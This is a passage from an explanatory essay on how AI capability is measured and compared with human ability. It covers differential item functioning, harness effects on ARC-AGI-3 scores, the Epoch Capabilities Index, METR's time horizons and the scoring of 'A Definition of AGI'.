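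Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked for DIF between people and six chatbots, an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One test had 22 chemistry questions, which 931 high-school students had answered. The other had 40 mathematical questions from a university entrance exam, with more than 4,800 test-takers. For each question, they estimated the probability $P$ of a correct answer with this equation:

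$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3\,(R \times G)$$

$R$ is the test-taker's score on all the other questions, used as an estimate of ability. $G$ is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If $\beta_2$ differs from zero, the question favours one group. If $\beta_3$ differs from zero, the size or direction of the advantage changes with ability.

The method flagged ten of the chemistry questions, of which four favoured the chatbots and six favoured the students. It also flagged ten of the 40 entrance-exam questions. To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with random groups of people in place of the chatbots. The entrance exam produced none. Three chemistry questions produced many, including one of the ten flagged, and all three barely distinguished strong students from weak ones.

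Average scores would have hidden most of this. The students got 71% of the chemistry questions right on average and the chatbots 76%, but they did well on different questions:

| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 7 | 97% | 67% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |

Across all 22 questions, the two groups' percentages have a correlation of about −0.07, so a question's difficulty for students is almost useless for predicting its difficulty for the chatbots. Two chemistry experts who examined the flagged questions found that the chatbots did unexpectedly well on questions that required applying a formal rule or had a tempting wrong answer based on a common misconception. The chatbots did unexpectedly badly on questions with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations.

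Zeinfeld and colleagues tested only six chatbots, but they ran each one 20 times and counted the 120 runs as separate test-takers. The results are strong evidence about those six systems but weak evidence about chatbots in general. The newer three's very high scores also raise the possibility that some of the questions were in their training data.

A chatbot's pattern of right and wrong answers can reveal that a person didn't write them. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (2024) used person-fit statistics, which measure how unusual such a pattern is, given how hard the questions are for people. For example, a student who solves the hardest questions but misses several easy ones fits badly. These statistics distinguished answers by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from those of people, and also differed between the three chatbots. If the tests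 had been invariant, the chatbots' answers should have looked like those of people of similar ability.

### Laboratory tasks

Psychologists also use simple laboratory tasks to isolate particular mental processes. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 such tasks to 54 open models and compared the results with published human data. Changes in task conditions often affected models and people in the same direction, but the two groups made quite different mistakes.

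In the Stroop task, test-takers name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. The conflict reduced people's accuracy from 98% to 93% and the models' from 93% to 56%. In another task, test-takers see a series of letters and decide whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Both groups wrongly reported more matches when a letter had appeared recently in the wrong position. But the models also reported matches for 33% of other non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. The models were better than people at repeating lists of nine digits (75% against 33%) and worse at reversing lists of three (61% against 96%).

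Hou and colleagues also tested whether the models' abilities divide up as psychologists expect. They sorted the tasks into five groups: working memory, control of attention, memory for events, social reasoning and judging one's own knowledge. If these groups reflected separate abilities in models, a model's score on one memory task should help predict its score on another, even after accounting for its general level of performance. The groups gave no reliable advantage in predicting scores over random groups of the same sizes.

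This is the most direct evidence that the configural level may fail for ability tests, but it is incomplete. No sample of people had taken all 13 tasks, so Hou and colleagues could not check whether people's scores would form those five groups. The text versions also changed what some tasks require. For example, the digits stayed visible while the models answered, so repeating them hardly required memory. Also, 51 of the 54 models had to answer without reasoning first. The other three were better than people at telling real matches from letters in the wrong position, so some of these differences may not apply to newer systems that reason before answering.

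### People and models on a common scale

Benchmarks with human scores show the same kind of reversal as the worked example. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, but score near chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Many models do the reverse. A single scale of ability can't reproduce both results, because it would have to rank people above the models for one test and below them for the other.

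Researchers ran into this problem in 2026 when they added people to a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. They included nine human tiers, from the average person to committees of experts. To make a single scale work, they had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which has the same effect as removing the puzzle tests from the worked example. In September they replaced the single scale with four:

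| Scale | Typical benchmarks | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About equal to a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly solved tests | Unknown, because recent models have not taken them |

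Four scales are more informative than a single rank because they can show whether machines have reached the human level in each kind of ability. But the statistical model gives each benchmark the same difficulty and loadings for people and machines, so it assumes that the tests are invariant once there are enough scales. Its results therefore can't confirm that assumption.

The data are also very sparse. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. When the researchers fitted their statistical model without further assumptions, different runs produced different sets of scales. They then assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new AI model in a family is likely to improve on the last. The runs then agreed on the four scales but not on where people belong on them.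 The best AI models surpassed the average person in fluid intelligence in six of ten runs but not in the other four, and both solutions fit the scores equally well.

### Why nobody has run a full test

A full test of invariance would require people and models to take the same test battery, with results for every question. It would also require a factor model that fits each group well enough to compare loadings and intercepts. Suitable data don't currently exist for either group.

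Researchers have few independent language models to test. A one-factor model of 12 tests has 12 loadings, 12 intercepts and 12 error variances, so researchers have to estimate 36 numbers for each group. Hou and colleagues tested 54 language models, but these came from only 23 families. Sühr and colleagues (2026) discuss a leaderboard of about 4,500 models, but far fewer of these are independent. Nobody has defined a representative sample of language models, and any sample would soon be out of date.

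Human data are limited mostly by secrecy. Säuberli and colleagues point out that exam boards keep their questions confidential so they can reuse them, and rarely release individual test-takers' answers. Researchers can often find out that, for example, 60% of students solved a question, but not whether the same students also solved the next one. They can use these percentages to compare how difficult the questions are, but not to estimate factor loadings.

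Research on *g* in other animals avoids these difficulties because it doesn't usually need to put animals and people on a common scale. To look for *g* in mice, researchers give many mice the same learning tasks, such as mazes, and check whether those that learn one task quickly also learn the others quickly. Researchers do much the same with chimpanzees, using tasks suited to them. A general factor among mice describes how mice differ from one another, and researchers don't use it to compare mice with people. Some primate research does compare species, but a factor that distinguishes species may not be the one that distinguishes individuals within a species.

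Like the studies of mice, factor analyses of AI benchmarks can establish a general factor among language models even if no human test is invariant across people and models. But a model's position on that factor, however high, can't show that the model has reached or passed the human level.

### Anchor questions and tests built for AI

Psychometricians rarely find perfect invariance even between groups of people, but they can handle small failures by using partial invariance. They let the biased tests have different intercepts or loadings in each group and base the comparison on the rest. If four out of five tests work equally well for both groups and the fifth gives one group an extra 40 marks, the other four are enough to compare average abilities. This works best when failures are few, and Zeinfeld and colleagues flagged nearly half of the questions in the chemistry test.

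The remaining tests or questions act as anchors, which fix a common scale for both groups. The difficulty is to know which ones are unbiased, because test scores alone can't settle it. For any number $c$,

$$\alpha + \lambda\,\xi = (\alpha - \lambda c) + \lambda\,(\xi + c)$$

We can therefore raise every machine's ability by $c$, lower all the machines' intercepts to compensate, and predict exactly the same scores. In the worked example, suppose each unit of ability is worth 10 marks on both tests. The machines' averages of 90 and 20, against 50 and 50 for people, then fit three different accounts:

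- Machines and people have equal ability. The knowledge test favours machines by 40 marks, and the puzzle test favours people by 30.
- The knowledge test is a fair anchor. Machines are four units abler, and the puzzle test puts them at a disadvantage of 70 marks.
- The puzzle test is a fair anchor. Machines are three units less able, and the knowledge test gives them an advantage of 70 marks.

The same problem affects the search for DIF. Zeinfeld and colleagues matched chatbots with students by their scores on the other questions. If chatbots lose marks on diagrams, this method matches them with weaker students, and they then seem unexpectedly good at questions without diagrams. The analysis shows convincingly that the relative difficulty of the questions differs between chatbots and students, but it can't determine which questions are fair.

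Test designers comparing groups of people can use outside evidence, such as what each group learned at school, to find questions that put both groups on equal terms. To compare people with machines, they would have to judge this from the content of the questions. Such questions would be hard to identify because the machine may have read millions of similar ones, while the person has learned from seeing and handling objects.

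Sühr and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that researchers should stop using human tests to measure traits in AI and instead develop tests specifically for it. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. The comparison seems to fit personality tests better than ability tests, because a model that solves an equation has solved it, whatever process it used. They are still right on the narrower point that a model's score need not reflect the same ability as a person's.

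They propose starting from the ways models differ, rather than from a list of human traits. Researchers could also change the order of the answers and test the same model again with no memory of the first attempt. But a test designed for AI isn't necessarily valid. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used a questionnaire made for language models and still found that the models' self-descriptions did not match their behaviour.

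Tests built only for AI would also rule out the comparison with people that many definitions of AGI require. A company or regulator could still compare how many tasks a machine and people each complete, because measuring only success on those tasks doesn't require assuming a common underlying ability.

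## Are scores comparable between AI systems, over time and across test conditions?

Counting the tasks a system completes avoids assumptions about shared human abilities, but someone still has to decide what counts as the system. In a school exam, the test-taker is a person, and the exam board lists what they may bring into the room. In an AI test, the developer supplies a trained model, and whoever runs the test adds a harness, a computing budget and sometimes tools.

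### The model or the model with its harness?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write from one request to the next. The adapter also keeps the model's internal reasoning, and condenses long conversations to fit in the model's memory.

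The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which determines how much a model reasons before it acts. The first is from the maximum setting and the second from a lower one. The full results show that this matters little for the comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
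| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

One trained model therefore has twelve scores, from 17.5% to 99.9%. At maximum effort, the run with the adapter cost less than the standard run (about $17,000 compared with about $26,000), so a bigger budget doesn't explain the adapter's advantage. We can't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points, because the gap between the two setups is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort.

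A few weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

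ARC Prize now reports both standard harness and adapter scores. It defends the standard harness because every developer's model gets the same interface, and because it thinks a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. But the same harness may still put some models at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so removing it may handicap them more than a model trained without it. Someone choosing a product will care more about the adapter score, because OpenAI's own products also keep the earlier reasoning.

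Tools also make scores harder to compare. In another harness, Astra could run code, and it wrote maze solvers and other small programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

It can also be unclear which model to credit for a result. Within days of the claims that AGI had arrived, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. As the AGI Society points out, Astra cannot necessarily do alone what several systems achieve together. The Microsoft contract would have raised the same issue because it required a single system.

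### Near-duplicates and familiar questions

Researchers estimate a benchmark's difficulty from a sample of models, and near-duplicates distort that sample. Suppose ten unrelated models average 50% on a benchmark, and one of them scores 80%. If its developer releases nine slight variations with the same score, the average rises to 64%, and the benchmark looks easier even though its questions haven't changed. Near-duplicates also make results look more certain than they are, which is why Ilić and Gignac removed so many models from their sample. Astra's twelve configurations would cause the same problem if a researcher entered each as a separate model.

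A test question is easier for a model that saw it during training. When only some models have seen a question, models of equal ability have unequal chances of answering it correctly, which is called differential item functioning (DIF). Comparisons over time are especially vulnerable because a benchmark published in 2023 can be in the training data of a 2026 model but not of a 2022 model.

Test designers can keep questions private to make it less likely that models train on them, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does with some of its tasks. Developers can still train on similar material. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, benchmark scores make the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones look smaller than it is.

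### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Even clean scores are hard to compare over many years, because benchmarks become too easy. By 2026, all new models may score close to 100% on a test that separated the models of 2023, while the 2023 models would have scored zero on the tests that separate the new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to put such tests on one scale, and Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

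The index applies item response theory (IRT) with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope, the counterpart of a question's discrimination. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, the puzzle series' first generation, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points.

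Models don't all have to take the same tests. For example, an old benchmark might have difficulty 130 and a new one difficulty 160, both with a slope of 0.1. Model X took only the old one, scoring 27%, and Model Z took only the new one, scoring 73%. Model Y took both, scoring 82% on the old one and 18% on the new one.

- On the old benchmark, going from 27% to 82% takes 25 points of capability, so Y is 25 points above X.
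- On the new benchmark, going from 18% to 73% also takes 25 points, so Z is 25 points above Y.

X and Z are therefore 50 points apart, although they share no test. In practice nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities. The original analysis did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

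The formula uses the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all predictions the same. Doubling them all and halving the slopes would also change nothing. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Every other model's uncertainty is relative to these two anchors. A model's value can also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new results, even if its own benchmark scores have not changed.

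### One difficulty for every model

The index gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope for all models. The formula therefore can't represent a benchmark that is harder for some models than for others of equal capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, but chose one for simplicity. The simplification works fairly well, with predictions accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

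The errors follow a pattern, however. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. In effect, SWE-bench Verified was easier for Claude than for an equally capable Gemini model. Epoch AI has called this kind of specialisation "Claudiness", and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

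Different harnesses add to the problem. Ho and colleagues note that many of the scores they collected from outside sources came from different harnesses, even on the same benchmark. The effect can be large. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. If the slope were 0.21, as for the original ARC-AGI, those scores would imply capabilities almost 18 points apart, nearly the whole distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The index averages over many benchmarks, so one changed score would change a model's overall estimate much less than that. But a developer whose models were tested with the better harness on every benchmark would gain on all of them.

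### Does a question stay equally hard in translation?

Researchers can use translated benchmarks to check how stable question difficulty is, because the same models answer the same questions and only the language changes. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, did this with about 100 language models. They used 250 school mathematics problems from MGSM in 11 languages and 400 questions from a multilingual version of MMLU in seven languages.

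Some languages are harder for models overall, so the researchers had to separate this effect from changes in the difficulty of particular questions. They estimated each question's difficulty in each language. They then aligned each language's scale with the English one, using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks changed least as anchors. Finally, they tested whether each remaining question was noticeably harder or easier than in English.

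On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of the tested MMLU questions showed significant differential item functioning (DIF). Swahili had the highest rates, at 63% on MGSM and 69% on MMLU, and Telugu also reached 63% on MGSM.

| Benchmark | Questions with DIF, average | Range across languages | Average size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 logits |
| MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 logits |

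A logit is a unit of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, a translation that makes the question 1.14 logits harder lowers that chance to 24%, and one that makes it 1.50 logits harder lowers it to 18%. A translation that made the question easier by the same amounts would raise the chance to 76% or 82%.

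Across both benchmarks, the probability of success changed by an average of about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 among the questions with significant DIF. The first figure is a little smaller than the examples suggest because probabilities level off, so doubling a large shift in logits doesn't double the change in percentage points. With a 38-point change, a question with a 50% chance of success in English has a 12% or an 88% chance in the other language.

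Slopes were even less stable than difficulties. The rank correlation of question difficulties between two languages averaged about 0.5 on both benchmarks, but for slopes it was only about 0.1. A common scale works only if difficulties and slopes both stay constant.

These figures don't refute the Epoch index. Dhar and colleagues compared languages rather than developers, and they looked at single questions. The index uses total benchmark scores, in which some questions getting harder and others easier would partly cancel out. The models they tested all had fewer than 20 billion parameters and came from a public leaderboard. If many were variations on the same few originals, some of the DIF may look more certain than it is. As in comparisons between people and machines, the questions used as anchors because their ranks were stable could all have shifted in difficulty together.

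But the results show that a question's difficulty can change, even for the same models. An index that mixes tests taken in different languages would need to check whether difficulty differs between those languages.

Rankings were much more consistent across languages. Dhar and colleagues selected half the questions in one language by difficulty, ranked models by their scores on those questions, and compared that ranking with the one from the full test in another language. For models left out of the original estimation, the typical rank correlation was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on MMLU. A translated test can therefore usually put two models in the right order even if it measures the gap between them unreliably.

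### METR's time horizon

METR expresses capability in a unit people already understand, the time a task takes a human expert. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete with 50% probability. The horizon doesn't measure how long the system can work, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

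METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system then attempts each task six times. In its original method, METR fits a curve to each system's results, in which the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount every time the human time $t$ doubles:

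$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

The predicted chance of success is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{a/b}$. If $a = 4.2$ and $b = 0.6$, with time in minutes, this horizon is $2^7$, or 128 minutes. The predicted chance of success is 65% for a 64-minute task and 86% for a 16-minute task. The system's 80% horizon would be about 26 minutes.

A system with a two-hour horizon can consistently solve some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also for people new to a project, such as freelancers, who need longer than people who already know the code.

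The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, reached 719 minutes, or about 12 hours.

The last figure is very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives it a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the best models could do nearly all the tasks in the suite, and that long tasks are few and often lack measured human times. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned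 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they did worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A horizon for checkable software tasks may therefore not hold for other work, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

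Test conditions also affect scores. Before the main test, METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to pick a harness that suits it. By contrast, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on a different set of tasks without letting it write out its reasoning, and put its horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The gap between this and Opus 4.6's 12 hours doesn't show that Astra is less capable, because the tasks and test conditions were different.

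### Is progress linear or exponential?

AI progress has looked like a fairly straight line on the Epoch index and an exponential curve on METR's time horizon. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability in equal units.

Ho and colleagues provide the figures to show this. They found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, before Epoch AI rescaled it. They also fitted a formula that converts capability to METR's time horizon and accounted for 85% of the variation in its logarithm:

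$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

Starting from GPT-4's capability of 1.60, two years of steady progress look like this:

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.60 | 2.15 | 2.70 |
| Time horizon | 4 minutes | 29 minutes | 3.6 hours |

Each year, capability rises by a constant amount and the horizon grows by a factor of 7.6. When Epoch AI launched the index, it gave a similar rule of thumb of about five points on the current scale for every doubling of the horizon.

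An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal units, so that going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Epoch AI describes its index as linear in this sense, and suggests that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the size of each step comes from the formula and not from the data. We can see this by rewriting the formula with $K = e^{C}$ for capability and $B = e^{D}$ for difficulty:

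$$\text{score} = \frac{K^{\alpha}}{K^{\alpha} + B^{\alpha}}$$

This version predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark. But if $C$ grows by a constant amount each year, $K$ grows by a constant multiple, so progress that is linear in $C$ is exponential in $K$. No benchmark result could show which version has the true units. Lewis adds that the S-shaped curve is also a choice, because straight lines that stop at 0% and 100% fit the index's original data just as well.

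The time horizon may still face this objection, even though minutes are real units with a real zero. Lewis accepts that they are real units of time but denies that they are equal units of capability. If they were, the 426-minute gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which amounts to 293 minutes. Measured in doublings, the same step is about 1.3, compared with 6.2 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. That seems far more sensible, but this judgment rests on common sense rather than measurement.

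Lewis also suggests why horizons grow exponentially. The time people need may rise exponentially as a task gets harder, so steady gains in ability would make the length of task a system can do grow exponentially too. An adult can recall a product from the multiplication table in a second, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. If this is right, the exponential curve depends as much on how long people take as on progress in AI.

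Counting in doublings doesn't make the steps equal, however. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their model was also better than METR's method at predicting results it had not been fitted to.

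### What the scales can still support

Lewis's argument doesn't affect rankings, because any rescaling that keeps higher values higher also keeps the models in the same order. Models' values on the Epoch index have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ranks, so much of the information in the index is the order. Ranking models still requires comparable test conditions and differences between their scores that are larger than the measurement error. The ranking also depends on the choice of benchmarks, since adding difficult coding tests will favour models that are good at coding.

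Researchers can also use the index to predict a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't taken, then check the prediction by running the test. This doesn't require equal units. The time horizon instead describes the length of software tasks that a system completes half of the time. The trend in horizons is more reliable than any single value. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, and the published data don't allow a check of this.

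Claims that progress has sped up need more caution. Both measures show an acceleration in 2024, but Lewis suggests that a change of tests could have produced it in each case, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at about the time that developers began to release reasoning models, and benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. METR's horizon began to grow faster at about the point where models had mastered its shortest tasks and moved on to a different set. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would produce much the same charts.

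## Can an AI system be scored against a profile of human abilities?

The Epoch index and METR's time horizon each describe an AI system with a single number, which depends on the tasks researchers had available. Another approach takes a list of human abilities and checks the system against each one. The result doesn't depend on how other AI systems perform, and it fits the everyday meaning of "general" as breadth.

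### "A Definition of AGI"

The best-known proposal of this kind is by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), whose paper *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The group includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop CHC theory, the standard classification of human abilities. They chose ten broad abilities based on that theory and gave each one 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

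These are the scores in the latest version, with an example of a task for each ability:

| Ability (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0% | 7% |
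| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been rotated | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
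| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The ten abilities divide into 47 smaller components, worth between one and six percentage points each. For long-term memory retrieval, for instance, six points are for producing ideas and words fluently and four are for not making things up. GPT-5 got four of the six points for fluency and none for accuracy.

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, its weakest ability. It could not retain new information from one conversation to the next. It also got no points for visual reasoning or for remembering sounds, and it passed only three of the ten speed tests, those for reading, writing and arithmetic.

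At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from handling images and sound, which the scored version of GPT-4 could not do at all. Most of the rest came from reasoning and mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the definition's tasks, give examples, and let anyone grade a system with the best tests available at the time, rather than with a fixed set of questions. They argue that a fixed data set rarely covers a whole ability and that developers sometimes train on material very close to the test. Graders can rephrase questions to guard against such training. Two graders may give the same system different scores, a disadvantage that Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

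GPT-5 came out in 2025, so its profile is weak evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 would score. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone may grade a newer model, but the score would be that grader's own estimate.

### What the definition takes from psychometrics

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities, and many of their tasks, from a century of factor analysis on people, but not their weights. Their definition counts reasoning and reaction speed equally. Weights based on factor loadings would probably count reasoning for more, because tests of fluid reasoning have some of the highest loadings on *g* in people.

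They also didn't estimate a general factor for AI systems, and couldn't have with only two profiles. With two test-takers, the correlation between any two tests is either 1 or −1, or is undefined because both test-takers got the same score on one of the tests. The AGI score is therefore a checklist total. In people, a total over many tests is a reasonable estimate of *g* because the tests correlate, but nobody has shown that these ten abilities correlate across AI systems.

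Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the abilities equally to prioritise breadth, and they concede that other weights could be reasonable. Even with equal weights, the total depends on how we divide up the abilities. If we merged general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into one ability, much like Cattell's crystallised intelligence, GPT-5 would score 47%. If we instead merged the two kinds of long-term memory, it would score 61%.

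A list of abilities based on people may also suit machines badly. Hendrycks and colleagues defend theirs by arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They made some changes for machines, such as giving points for generating images and short videos, which no standard intelligence test requires of people. But they did not test whether the abilities divide up the same way in AI systems, or whether the adapted tests measure the same thing in a model as in a person. Hou and colleagues' study of laboratory tasks suggests that the abilities may divide up differently in AI systems.

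The human standard is untested, because no sample of well-educated adults has taken the whole battery. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not someone with a college degree. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes it to represent the human level, which is a natural reading of the definition. The sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Most graduates would presumably miss some of these. Without knowing what real adults score, we can't tell how far below them 57% is.

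The definition still improves on the contracts and laws that refer to general AI by naming the abilities it covers and separating AGI from profit. But Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and do not claim to predict which jobs AI will automate, so a system could score 100% without meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter.

### Averages that penalise weak abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead proposes changing how the total is calculated. An ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for weak ones, and Fourati argues that a general system should have no critical weakness.

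Fourati uses a family of averages called generalised means. For $n$ abilities with scores $s_i$, they are

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent $p$ controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At $p = 1$, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. At $p = -1$, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

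Two invented profiles of ten abilities show the difference:

| Mean | Five abilities at 100, five at 20 | Nine abilities at 100, one at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60 | 90 |
| Geometric | 45 | 0 |
| Harmonic | 33 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 0 |

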